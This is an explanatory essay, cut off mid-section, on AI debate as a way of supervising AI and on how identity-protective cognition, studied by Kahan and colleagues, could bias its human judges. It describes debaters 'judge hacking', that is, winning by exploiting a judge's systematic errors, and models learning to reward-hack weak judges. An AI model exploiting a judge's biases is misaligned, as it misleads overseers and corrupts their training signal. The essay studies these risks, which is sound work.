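# Identity-protective cognition in the human judges of AI debate

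## AI debate and its reliance on a human judge

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. The developer can use the verdicts to train the systems, rewarding the winner of each debate so that they get better at winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It depends heavily on the judge, because if judges keep favouring a wrong answer, training teaches the systems to give it. One possible cause of such judgments is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to assess evidence in ways that keep one's beliefs in line with those of a group one belongs to.

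### Why have AI systems argue at all

Developers shape chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better.

People can often judge an AI's output by looking at it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, nobody could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. Other outputs are harder to judge. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of AI-written code whether it will run. The difficulty grows with autonomous agents. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), even an expert would find it very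 hard to judge an agent's full output directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI research agent that takes on questions worth 5 to 15 days of human labour and returns something like a research paper, which somebody must then decide whether to reward.

When people cannot check answers, they still prefer some over others, and may do so for bad reasons. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that human evaluators often favour flattering or persuasive responses over truthful ones. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it themselves.

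Debate rewards a second system, as capable as the first, for finding and pointing out a flaw in the first system's answer. The judge then only has to recognise the flaw.

### One debate, from question to reward

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a holiday.

1. Both debaters receive the question: where should I go on vacation?
2. Each states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali.
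3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and training makes the winning kind of play more likely next time.

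Bali looks better at step two, impossible after the passport objection, and possible again after the reply. The debate therefore continues until the losing side has no argument left that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

A single model can play both Alice and Bob, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judges' verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates. This second model would also learn the judges' mistakes. After training, the developer can skip the debate and ask the debating model for its answer, with no opponent there to object.

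In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, but experimenters usually assign the sides, so one debater must defend something false. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, written simultaneously so that neither had the last word. The judge chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterwards.

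To train on a judge's verdict, a developer converts it into a numerical reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model solve mathematics problems while a copy of it criticised the solutions and a weaker AI model judged the debate. They sampled the judge eight times per debate. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

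Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it before deciding. An experiment that hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters introduced this comparison to the field, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, since the evaluator hears one articulate system that nobody contradicts. If the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it will be right half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, add a simpler baseline, in which the judge answers without help from the AI.

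### The honest-play hypothesis

Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that telling a lie that survives the debate is harder than exposing one. If that is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win, and two well-trained debaters should both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, state the hypothesis in terms of the audience. The best play is the argument most convincing to a human, and they hope that such play produces true and useful answers. The debaters have no separate motive to be truthful, because truth affects their reward only through the judge.

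The formal argument for the hypothesis comes from complexity theory. In it, the judge is a fast procedure H that reads a question q and some arguments and returns yes or no. With one advocate, as in consultancy, the system accepts an answer if ∃x H(q, x), that is, if some argument x gets a yes. With an opponent, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice needs an argument x that still gets a yes whatever the reply y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play before a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the class of problems the judge could settle alone or with one advocate.

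A debate about how many primes there are below a million shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states the total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

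The judge has only one small task here, and the theorem assumes the judge does it correctly. Suppose Alice correctly counts nearly eighty thousand primes, but the judge firmly believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. If Bob knows about this mistake, he can steer every split towards 91, and Alice will lose because her correct count excludes it.

A human judge has to follow an argument that may use unfamiliar concepts, and has to accept that a single refuted point can defeat a whole case. Irving and colleagues expect trouble with the second requirement. If one debater makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and the opponent shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. The judge must also be willing to give up a belief. In a section headed "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", they consider a debater who opens with a falsehood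 the judge already believes. The honest reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They connect this with belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic.

In the one formal experiment in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the judge was not a human but an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and the right answer won 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. The classifier had no political or social identity to protect, so this result doesn't show how identity-protective cognition would affect a human judge. Another paper from the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether the central claim of debate holds outside statements that are easy to fact-check. Later evidence from human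 judges gives some cause for doubt. Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric aimed at cognitive biases moved verdicts towards whichever side used it, right or wrong.

### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell leave open whether people are good enough judges, because debate could either reduce a judge's bias or amplify it. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias, an honest debater can reveal it, and the verdict is better than the judge could have reached alone. Debate also helps a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. But if a judge readily accepts evidence that reinforces the bias and dismisses explanations of why that evidence is bad, a debater's best strategy is to supply more of it, and the debates end up more biased than the judge was to begin with.

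On this view, debate amplifies what the judge brings to it. Irving and Askell infer that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for judges below it. They acknowledge that this threshold is "only intuition". The region between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

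In the one piece of training evidence here, debate seems to get worse gradually as the judge gets weaker, rather than failing abruptly below a threshold. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their AI judge further, the model under training learned to exploit it faster, and an extra round of debate made up for the loss. But the questions were mathematics problems, and the judge had no stake in the answers. For human judges, it seems more worrying that the threshold may change with the question. The same person could be well above it on a question about code and well below it on a question about immigration.

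Experts are not necessarily strong judges. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expertise in a field reduces bias, but add that "expert" political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They also distinguish knowledge of a field from the ability to judge an argument. Expertise often fails to transfer from one field to another, and they leave open whether skill at judging arguments transfers better.

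### Random and systematic error

A judge who is right 70% of the time may or may not be good enough for debate. It depends on how the errors fall. Compare two judges with that same score:

- One errs by chance, with a fresh 30% risk at every reading: the majority of 25 readings is right about 98% of the time.
- One always errs on the same three questions in ten: the majority of 25 readings is right 70% of the time, exactly like a single reading.

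A judge's random errors affect training differently from fixed ones. If the judge errs at random three times in ten, the truth wins 70% of the time on any question, so training rewards honesty on every question. If the judge always errs on the same three questions out of ten, the lie wins every time on those three, so training rewards lying there. Errors that recur in the same direction on the same kind of question are systematic errors, and researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting them.

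Even the digit classifier had systematic weaknesses. Its mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, whereas the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. The classifier was particularly easy to mislead into classifying a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, and the debaters found these weaknesses through search.

Sampling the judge more often does not remove the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues averaged eight votes in every condition, and when they trained a model without a critic, its reward still rose while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, so an opponent can neutralise some systematic errors by exposing them, but errors that survive exposure remain dangerous. In the post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, AISI researchers similarly argue from theory that enough samples will overcome noise, but that if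 the judge is systematically wrong, the protocol needs different questions and can be safe only if the judge's error rate is bounded.

### Questions with no answer key

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, experts can verify success and reliably agree about it. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The hard ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues include decisions about which lines of research deserve resources. Breaking such a task into smaller questions helps only partly, because current protocols assume that a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, while in practice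 experts will still disagree about some pieces.

Questions of policy, value and strategy mostly lack answers that anyone can check. Whether a government should raise the minimum wage, for example, depends on a fact nobody can look up in advance, the effect on employment, and on a value judgement about how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs. Irving and Askell doubt that anyone can cleanly separate facts from values when training a model. They also point out that if a trustworthy source of answers existed, developers would train on it directly instead of using debate, but without one, nobody can measure whether debate reached the right answer. Experimenters therefore test debate on questions whose answers they already know and hope that the results carry over. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues name subjective value judgements among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but ran their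 own tests on mathematics.

Many of these questions also divide people by group, and a judge may already have taken a side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) singles out contentious factual claims, on which judges hold strong prior beliefs, as a domain where cognitive biases can hamper oversight. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and contested values among the bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

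Buhl and colleagues, who set out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, make "good human input" a key assumption. They exclude questions that involve value judgements and keep to a domain where they expect less systematic human bias, which is reasonable for an AI research assistant. Irving and Askell would allow a similar restriction more generally, with AI systems declining the kinds of questions people judge badly. But this requires knowing which questions those are. When a question divides people by group, agreement among judges is poor evidence that they are judging well. Twenty-five judges from one political party may all reject the same sound argument, and a debater trained on their verdicts would learn to stop making it.

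## What identity-protective cognition is

*Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) defines identity-protective cognition as the tendency to credit and dismiss evidence selectively, in patterns that reflect the beliefs prevailing in one's group. Judges from one party who all reject the same sound argument may be sincere. Each finds it weak without realising that the party's position influenced that judgment. Much of the research on how this happens comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators in a programme called cultural cognition, which attributes disagreement about facts to people's cultural values.

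Identity-protective cognition involves only beliefs about facts, such as whether letting citizens carry concealed handguns raises or lowers the murder rate. The term describes how people weigh evidence, so it doesn't cover someone who shares a group's belief because the evidence favours it. It also applies only where a position on a fact has become what Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, calls a "badge of membership", which most never do. Kahan suspects that something besides evidence shapes these beliefs because a person's view on handguns, the climate or burying nuclear waste can often be used to guess their views on the other two, even though the evidence on each is unrelated.

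Psychologists class identity-protective cognition as a kind of motivated reasoning, in which a person unconsciously assesses information in a way that serves some goal other than accuracy. Here the goal is to keep one's standing in a group united by shared values. In other kinds of motivated reasoning, it might be to keep a good opinion of oneself or to justify something selfish.

### What a person gains by it

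Groups give their members material help, status and self-esteem. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan lists three ways a dissenting belief can endanger these benefits: it can estrange the person from other members, interfere with practices that matter to the group, or imply that the whole group is incompetent. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan (2016) builds on this to argue, in four steps, that the bias is rational for the individual.

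1. What an ordinary person believes about climate change has practically no effect on the climate or on climate policy.
2. Taking the wrong side can badly damage that person's standing with people whose support matters.
3. The person therefore gains by weighing evidence so as to arrive at the group's belief, whether or not it is true.
4. When everyone does this, opposing groups fail to converge on the best evidence, and everyone lives with the resulting policies.

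He calls the outcome a "tragedy of the science communication commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding one more animal.

The first step holds only where a person's belief has no practical consequences. A parent choosing a treatment for a sick child can suffer from being wrong, as can an investor, and Kahan accepts that people may reason differently in such roles. The step is open to doubt even for a voter, since a tiny chance of changing a national policy can matter a lot to somebody who cares about everyone the policy affects. The verdict of a judge in an AI debate does affect training, but it may be one among thousands, and the judge never sees its effect, so the judge is probably closer to the voter than to the parent.

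One objection to the second step is that members of a group hear only what a person says, so someone could repeat the group's line in company and keep a more accurate belief in private. There is some evidence that people do this. When Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015) offered rewards for correct answers to politically charged quiz questions, the gap between the parties' answers shrank, and they concluded that the gap "may be more illusory than real".

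Kahan replies that a quiz doesn't test how people weigh new evidence. He also distrusts the participants, who came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pennies, and who may guess which answer the researchers want. He regards the unpaid answers as the realistic ones, because nobody pays voters to be right in ordinary life. But he calls compelling the finding by Khanna and Sood (2016) that, when people interpreted data about gun control, payment reduced the politically biased answers of those who were best with numbers. It seems that some of those people could read the data correctly when they had a reason to. However, nobody can pay a judge for being right on a question whose correct answer isn't known.

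The third step is open to an older objection, that a belief may be useful to a person without that being why they hold it. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan warns that without a mechanism the explanation is circular: people hold the belief because it was useful, and the evidence for this is that it was useful. He therefore proposes mechanisms. For example, people accept arguments that suit their group more readily than arguments that don't, and they more easily remember disasters that fit the group's fears. These processes explain how group membership could bias a belief, but not why the bias should be greatest where dissenters have the most to lose, which the argument depends on. Kahan also points to experiments in which people with high scores for numeracy or reflection show more of the bias. This is evidence against a rival view that attributes the bias to hasty, intuitive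 thinking, since careful reasoners should then show less of it.

If half a country overrates a danger and the other half underrates it, their errors can cancel and leave the average opinion about right. But the two sides would have to be equally large and equally wrong, and nothing in an election ensures that.

### Worldviews in place of left and right

Testing this requires a way to tell which group a person belongs to. The cultural cognition researchers took their method from *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice the dangers that discredit ways of life they dislike. Someone who sees commerce as a source of injustice readily believes that industry is poisoning the air, while someone who values commerce resists the claim because accepting it would lead to restrictions.

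As Kahan describes the method, participants say how far they agree with a series of statements, thirty in the full version and twelve in the short one. The answers place each person on two scales:

- **Hierarchy versus egalitarianism** concerns whether goods, offices and duties should depend on things like sex, family and rank. A person who agrees that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves towards hierarchy.
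- **Individualism versus communitarianism** concerns whether people should fend for themselves or society should look after them, if necessary by limiting their choices. "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" counts towards individualism.

Karl Dake's earlier questionnaire measured each worldview separately, so a person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory made no definite prediction about such a person. The newer scales place each person at a single point between hierarchist and egalitarian.

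The two scales combine to give four outlooks. Kahan illustrates hierarchical individualism with the Marlboro Man, the cowboy in the cigarette advertisements. He resents outside interference with his ranch but expects his wife, children and ranch hands to keep to their places. He is unconcerned about global warming but worries about social deviance. An egalitarian communitarian is roughly his opposite. The other two outlooks are hierarchical communitarianism, which combines fixed social roles with collective responsibility, and egalitarian individualism, which rejects both.

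These outlooks overlap only modestly with party and ideology. In a national sample, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, found that the average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican and felt only slightly conservative, while the average egalitarian communitarian leaned Democrat and felt slightly liberal. Yet the two disagreed about climate change more than one would expect a self-described conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat to disagree. A single left-right scale would have placed both near the middle and understated their disagreement.

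This is a difficulty for Kahan's own argument. If the division reaches deep into what the Project describes as the largely apolitical middle, it includes many people who rarely discuss politics with anyone. They seem to have little to lose by changing their minds about the climate, perhaps too little to explain the bias.

Some of the scales' predictive power may also come from overlap between their statements and the views they are used to predict. A person who agrees that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money has already revealed something about their views on environmental policy. Douglas was among those who found that the statements had an "American feel", especially in their picture of hierarchy.

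### A survey about fear

Researchers in the United States had long found that white men fear many kinds of hazards, from pollution and handguns to blood transfusions and red meat, less than women and minorities do. They called this the white male effect. Gelman (2005), in *the white male*, quotes an earlier finding by Finucane and Slovic that the effect seemed to come from about 30% of the white men in their sample, who judged risks to be extremely low.

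Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, first reviewed existing explanations for why some groups worry about risk more than others. Better information can't be the reason, because the differences persist among equally educated people, and men and women differ even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk. Women's role as caregivers doesn't explain why African-American men worry roughly as much as women do. A sense of political powerlessness explains only part of the pattern.

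Their own hypothesis was that the fearless men are defending activities their status depends on. In a hierarchical way of life, men gain status through authority in industry and government, and women mainly through the home, so an accusation against industry threatens the men more. Guns also support men's status because they are associated with the roles of father, protector and provider.

The researchers tested this in a nationally representative survey of 1,800 Americans. Kahan reports that the racial difference in concern about the environment remained after controlling for income, education and liberal or conservative ideology, but disappeared once the analysis accounted for hierarchy and individualism. Hierarchical values were linked to scepticism about environmental risk much more strongly in men than in women. The difference between the sexes also disappeared when the analysis accounted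 for the extreme scepticism of white hierarchical men. Attitudes to guns followed the same pattern. Kahan and colleagues add that these men are not uniquely vulnerable, and that women, African Americans and egalitarian white men face identity threats of their own.

The result fits the hypothesis closely, but a survey of this kind shows only who believes what, because it doesn't ask anyone to weigh evidence. A hierarchical man who works for an oil company could give the same answers whether he was protecting his identity, protecting his wages, or repeating what his colleagues say.

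### Who counts as an expert

In an experiment for *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed members of the public profiles of scientists with excellent credentials. One scientist, "Robert Linden", was a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a Harvard doctorate and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants rated on a six-point scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that he was an expert on global warming. Other profiles covered nuclear waste and gun control. Half the participants read that the scientist considered the risk high, and the other half read that he considered it low.

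Kahan reports that participants' willingness to call the scientist an expert depended heavily on whether he took the position that prevailed in their own cultural group. His chair, doctorate and Academy membership were identical in both versions. The researchers also found that people on opposite sides of these disputes disagree about what most scientists think, as one would expect if each side mostly counts the scientists who agree with it.

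This could make it hard for an honest debater to win by citing authorities, because a judge who dislikes the conclusion can sincerely decide that the person cited is not an expert. Some of the effect may not depend on identity, though, since a reader who is already sure of a view about the climate has some reason to doubt an expert who contradicts it.

### One video, two protests

*‘They Saw a Protest’* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011; published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2012) asked people to judge events they could see for themselves. That task is closer to a debate judge's than the one in the profiles, which was to judge a source.

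Participants played jurors in a lawsuit that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked them from entering a building, while the protesters said they had only argued their case with passion. Both sides agreed that the key evidence was a video. The jurors watched it, reported what they had seen, and decided whether the protesters had broken a particular law. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, summarises that law as forbidding people to intentionally interfere with, obstruct, intimidate or threaten anyone trying to enter, leave or lawfully stay in a building.

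All the jurors saw the same footage. The researchers told half of them that it showed opponents of abortion outside an abortion clinic. They told the other half that it showed people outside a campus military recruitment centre protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that kept openly gay people out of the armed forces.

Such a film was hard to make, as Kahan recounts in the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest*, because the team found no stock footage that could pass for both protests. The people who go to one tend to look very different from those who go to the other. The team made the video from scenes in 90 minutes of footage shot in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2009, when the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for its demonstrations against gay people, drew a large crowd of counter-demonstrators. Before the experiment, they tested the video on judges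 and lawyers and confirmed that viewers would believe it showed either protest.

Jurors who believed they were watching the same protest disagreed sharply when their outlooks differed, as with egalitarian individualists and hierarchical communitarians. Jurors also disagreed with people who shared their outlook but had been told the video showed a different protest. They disagreed about events on the screen, such as whether the protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces and whether they had blocked the entrance.

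Comparing jurors who shared an outlook rules out some simple explanations. If hierarchical jurors just trusted the police or disliked demonstrations, they would have reported the same things whichever story they had heard. Instead, what they saw depended on whether the protesters' cause fit their outlook. The study also found a different pattern of conflict, between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, which the Cultural Cognition Project gives as a reason not to reduce the groups to liberals and conservatives.

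The lawyers among the researchers cared about this because American free-speech law lets the state punish threats and obstruction but not ideas. A jury is supposed to judge the protesters' conduct and ignore their cause. The law in the experiment mentioned only conduct, but the cause influenced the jurors without their noticing. Kahan concludes that the legal rule is psychologically unrealistic. Irving and colleagues' instruction to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing" could fail in the same way, even if judges believe they are following it.

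The experiment is also relevant to the hope that debaters can narrow a large dispute to one small point, as in the example of the primes below a million. In a dispute about a demonstration, debaters would narrow it to a few seconds of video and a question such as whether a man blocked the door. These jurors disagreed about that kind of question, so narrowing the dispute would not necessarily have settled it.

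But the jurors heard no one argue about the film. A debater could have stopped it when a pedestrian walked through the door, and we can't tell from the experiment whether that would have helped. The researchers also needed footage ambiguous enough to fit two stories, and clearer footage might have divided the jurors less. A juror who had read about blockades of abortion clinics might also expect to see one, whatever side he was on.

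### A subject on which few people had an opinion

Other habits of mind can also divide people along group lines or leave them with false beliefs. An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, helps distinguish them because about 80% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the technology. Kahan, Braman, Slovic, Gastil and Cohen (2009) gave some of their roughly 1,850 participants a balanced account of nanotechnology's risks and benefits and gave others no information. Each of the usual explanations predicts a different response from those who read the account.

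| Explanation | What steers the belief | Expected effect of the balanced account |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-protective cognition | Standing in one's group | The groups move apart, each towards its usual view of technology |
| Confirmation bias | What the person already believes | No clear split, since few people have a belief to confirm |
| Wishful thinking | What the person would like to be true | Most people move towards thinking it safe |
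| Deference to party leaders | Positions that leaders have taken | No split until leaders take sides |
| Plain ignorance | Lack of information or skill | The groups stay together or come closer |

The researchers estimated that, without information, 61% of hierarchical individualists and 61% of egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Kahan reports that among those who read the account, the figures were 86% and 23%, respectively.

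Ignorance can't easily explain why information made people disagree more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, later tested the same two explanations, ignorance and identity protection, against each other in an experiment on numeracy. Deference to leaders is an unlikely explanation because it requires leaders to have taken a position, and nanotechnology was hardly an election issue. Wishful thinking can't explain the disagreement if everyone wishes for safe and useful products. It works better if some people want industry to be guilty, but explaining why that wish follows cultural lines leads back to the group.

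People who already knew about nanotechnology viewed it favourably, which had led some observers to expect that the public would warm to it as word spread. But these people also saw little risk in nuclear power, genetically modified food, mad cow disease and private guns, and learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have given them those views. Among people with hierarchical values, the most individualistic were nearly 20 percentage points more likely than the least individualistic to say they were familiar with nanotechnology. The values that shaped how people read the information may therefore also have led some of them to seek it out.

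Confirmation bias is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. A reader with no opinion about nanotechnology may still believe that companies usually hide the dangers of their products, and that belief can affect how she judges a new product the first time she hears of it. Kahan argues that in confirmation bias the existing belief makes a person discount new evidence, whereas in identity protection group loyalty both produced the existing belief and distorts how the person weighs new evidence. The belief and the distortion are then linked only because they share a cause.

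Identity-protective cognition doesn't require an existing opinion about the question, so a developer can't avoid it just by recruiting judges who have never thought about it. Most of the readers in the nanotechnology experiment had never thought about nanotechnology, and a page of balanced information was enough to divide them.

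## Motivated numeracy and the political sophistication effect

In an experiment first reported in September 2013 and published in a journal in 2017, Kahan and colleagues found that the people who were best with numbers were the most divided along party lines. This suggests that judges hired for their reasoning skill could still divide by group loyalty, even though a developer might expect them to be harder to mislead and to follow the evidence when it helps the other side.

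Numeracy is the ability and disposition to understand and use quantitative information. Kahan and colleagues claim that numerate people use it selectively, so they polarize more over politically charged data. They call this motivated numeracy. The political sophistication effect is the broader claim that people with more political knowledge, education or reasoning skill show more partisan bias when judging evidence.

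### Two explanations of public conflict

The experiment compared two explanations of why Americans still disagree about issues like climate change and nuclear waste even though good evidence is easy to find.

According to the science comprehension thesis, people disagree because they understand the evidence poorly. Most know little science, and they rely on fast, intuitive judgement (System 1) for questions that need slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). A vivid accident then influences them more than a table of accident rates. If this is right, the obvious remedies are to teach people to reason better or to give the decisions to expert regulators whom politicians can't easily pressure.

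According to the identity-protective cognition thesis, people have enough reasoning ability, but conflict between groups misdirects it. People don't need to understand science to learn what their group believes, so even those who can't follow the evidence can adopt the group's position. Those who can follow the evidence face the same social pressure, and they can also use that skill to find support for the group's view. On questions that have not become signs of group membership, such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, Kahan and colleagues expect better reasoners to hold better-supported beliefs.

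Both theses imply that more numerate people will do better with data that have no political meaning. With political data, the gap between the parties should shrink as numeracy rises if poor comprehension causes the conflict, and grow if identity protection causes it.

### The skin cream problem

Participants read that medical researchers had developed a new cream for skin rashes. They also read that new treatments sometimes make rashes worse, and that rashes can get better or worse on their own. The researchers in the story gave the cream to some patients and not to others, and after two weeks they counted how many in each group had got better or worse. Iowa State University's *Survey Question*, a class exercise that reuses the problem, has these figures (the totals and percentages follow from them):

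| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

Participants had to decide whether the results linked the cream to a better or a worse chance of recovery. The correct answer is worse. WBUR's *Facts Be Damned* (2013) compares the shares of people who got worse, which were 25% among users and only 16% among non-users.

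Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some read across the top row, notice that 223 is much larger than 75, and conclude that the cream works. They ignore the patients without the cream, who recovered at a higher rate. Others read down the first column and notice that twice as many users as non-users got better, but they overlook the size of the groups. With 298 users and only 128 non-users, the users could easily account for most of the recoveries even if the cream were harmful.

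A reader has to compare proportions to get the answer right. About three users got better for each one who got worse, while the ratio among non-users was about five to one. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer, although the same shortcuts often lead to the right one in everyday life.

Another version had the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that 223 users got worse and 75 got better. In this version the cream helps, since 25% of users improved compared with 16% of non-users, but a hasty reader would conclude that it does harm. By using both versions, the researchers could separate skill from a general inclination to believe that medicines work.

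### The same numbers as a gun ban

For the political versions, Kahan and colleagues replaced the patients with cities. A city government was deciding whether to ban private citizens from carrying concealed handguns in public. Officials did not know whether a ban would reduce crime by leaving fewer people armed or increase it by making it harder for law-abiding people to defend themselves. Researchers had compared cities that had recently enacted a ban with cities that had none, and counted how many in each group saw crime fall or rise over the next year.

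The headings could again go either way:

| Cities with a ban | What the data support | What a hasty reader concludes | Whom the hasty answer suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime fell in 223 and rose in 75 | The ban goes with more crime | The ban goes with less crime | Liberal Democrats |
| Crime rose in 223 and fell in 75 | The ban goes with less crime | The ban goes with more crime | Conservative Republicans |

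Data are congenial to a reader when their correct interpretation supports the position of the reader's group, and uncongenial when it opposes that position. In this experiment the hasty answer is always wrong, so it supports the position of a reader's group only when the data are uncongenial. A liberal looking at the first row, for example, can accept the wrong answer without checking further because it supports the liberal position.

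### What the participants answered

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults in spring 2013, and each saw only one of the four versions. The researchers combined party and ideology into a single scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. They measured numeracy with nine word problems, of which the average participant solved 3.7. Three of the nine came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every problem has an obvious answer that is wrong. For example, if a coat and a scarf cost $110 together and the coat costs $100 more than the scarf, the scarf seems to cost $10 but actually costs $5.

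Across all versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Even among those who scored in the top half on numeracy, only 48% got the skin cream problem right. The figure reached 75% only among those who had solved at least seven of the nine numeracy problems, roughly the top tenth. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well on the skin cream problem. Among people in the top tenth who read the gun data, 57% were right.

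Kahan and colleagues then used a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a correct answer, to compare a person who had solved seven numeracy problems with one who had solved three. The coefficients they published imply roughly these accuracies:

| What the data support | Numeracy problems solved | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban goes with less crime | 3 | 40% | 19% |
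| The ban goes with less crime | 7 | 72% | 20% |
| The ban goes with more crime | 3 | 35% | 63% |
| The ban goes with more crime | 7 | 46% | 86% |

When opposing partisans read the same data, their rates of interpreting it correctly differed by an average of 25 percentage points (±10) if their numeracy was low and 45 points (±14) if it was high. Averaged over the two parties, highly numerate people were right about 79% of the time when the data fit their politics and 33% when it didn't. For less numerate people, the figures were about 52% and 27%.

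Numeracy greatly improved people's reading of data that suited their politics but barely changed their reading of data that didn't, so the gap between the parties widened even though neither side became less accurate. The figures are also evidence against the idea that participants ignored the table and gave their party's answer. If they had, the less numerate would have done as well as the numerate on data that suited their politics, but they did much worse.

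The evidence that numeracy widens the political gap is much weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. The regression term for politics affecting answers differently in the two gun versions has a coefficient of 1.28 and a z-score of 6.02, where the threshold for statistical significance is about 2. The term for this political difference growing with numeracy has a coefficient of 0.54 and a z-score of 2.17, just above that threshold. The extra polarization among the numerate is 20 percentage points, give or take 16. The most numerate tenth of the sample is only about 110 people, or perhaps 14 for each combination of the four versions and two political outlooks, so the estimates for highly numerate partisans depend a good deal on the shape of the fitted curve. Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success.

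Kahan and colleagues were surprised to find that, regardless of politics or numeracy, people were about 26 points more likely to be right when the data linked the ban to more crime. They suggest that many participants on both sides already expected a ban to fail. If so, people's answers were influenced by both their beliefs about guns and their group membership, and the two influences are hard to separate.

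### Checking only the unwelcome answer

Kahan and colleagues propose that the effect comes from differences in when people think hard. Careful reasoning is tiring, so people do it when they see some advantage in it, perhaps without realizing it.

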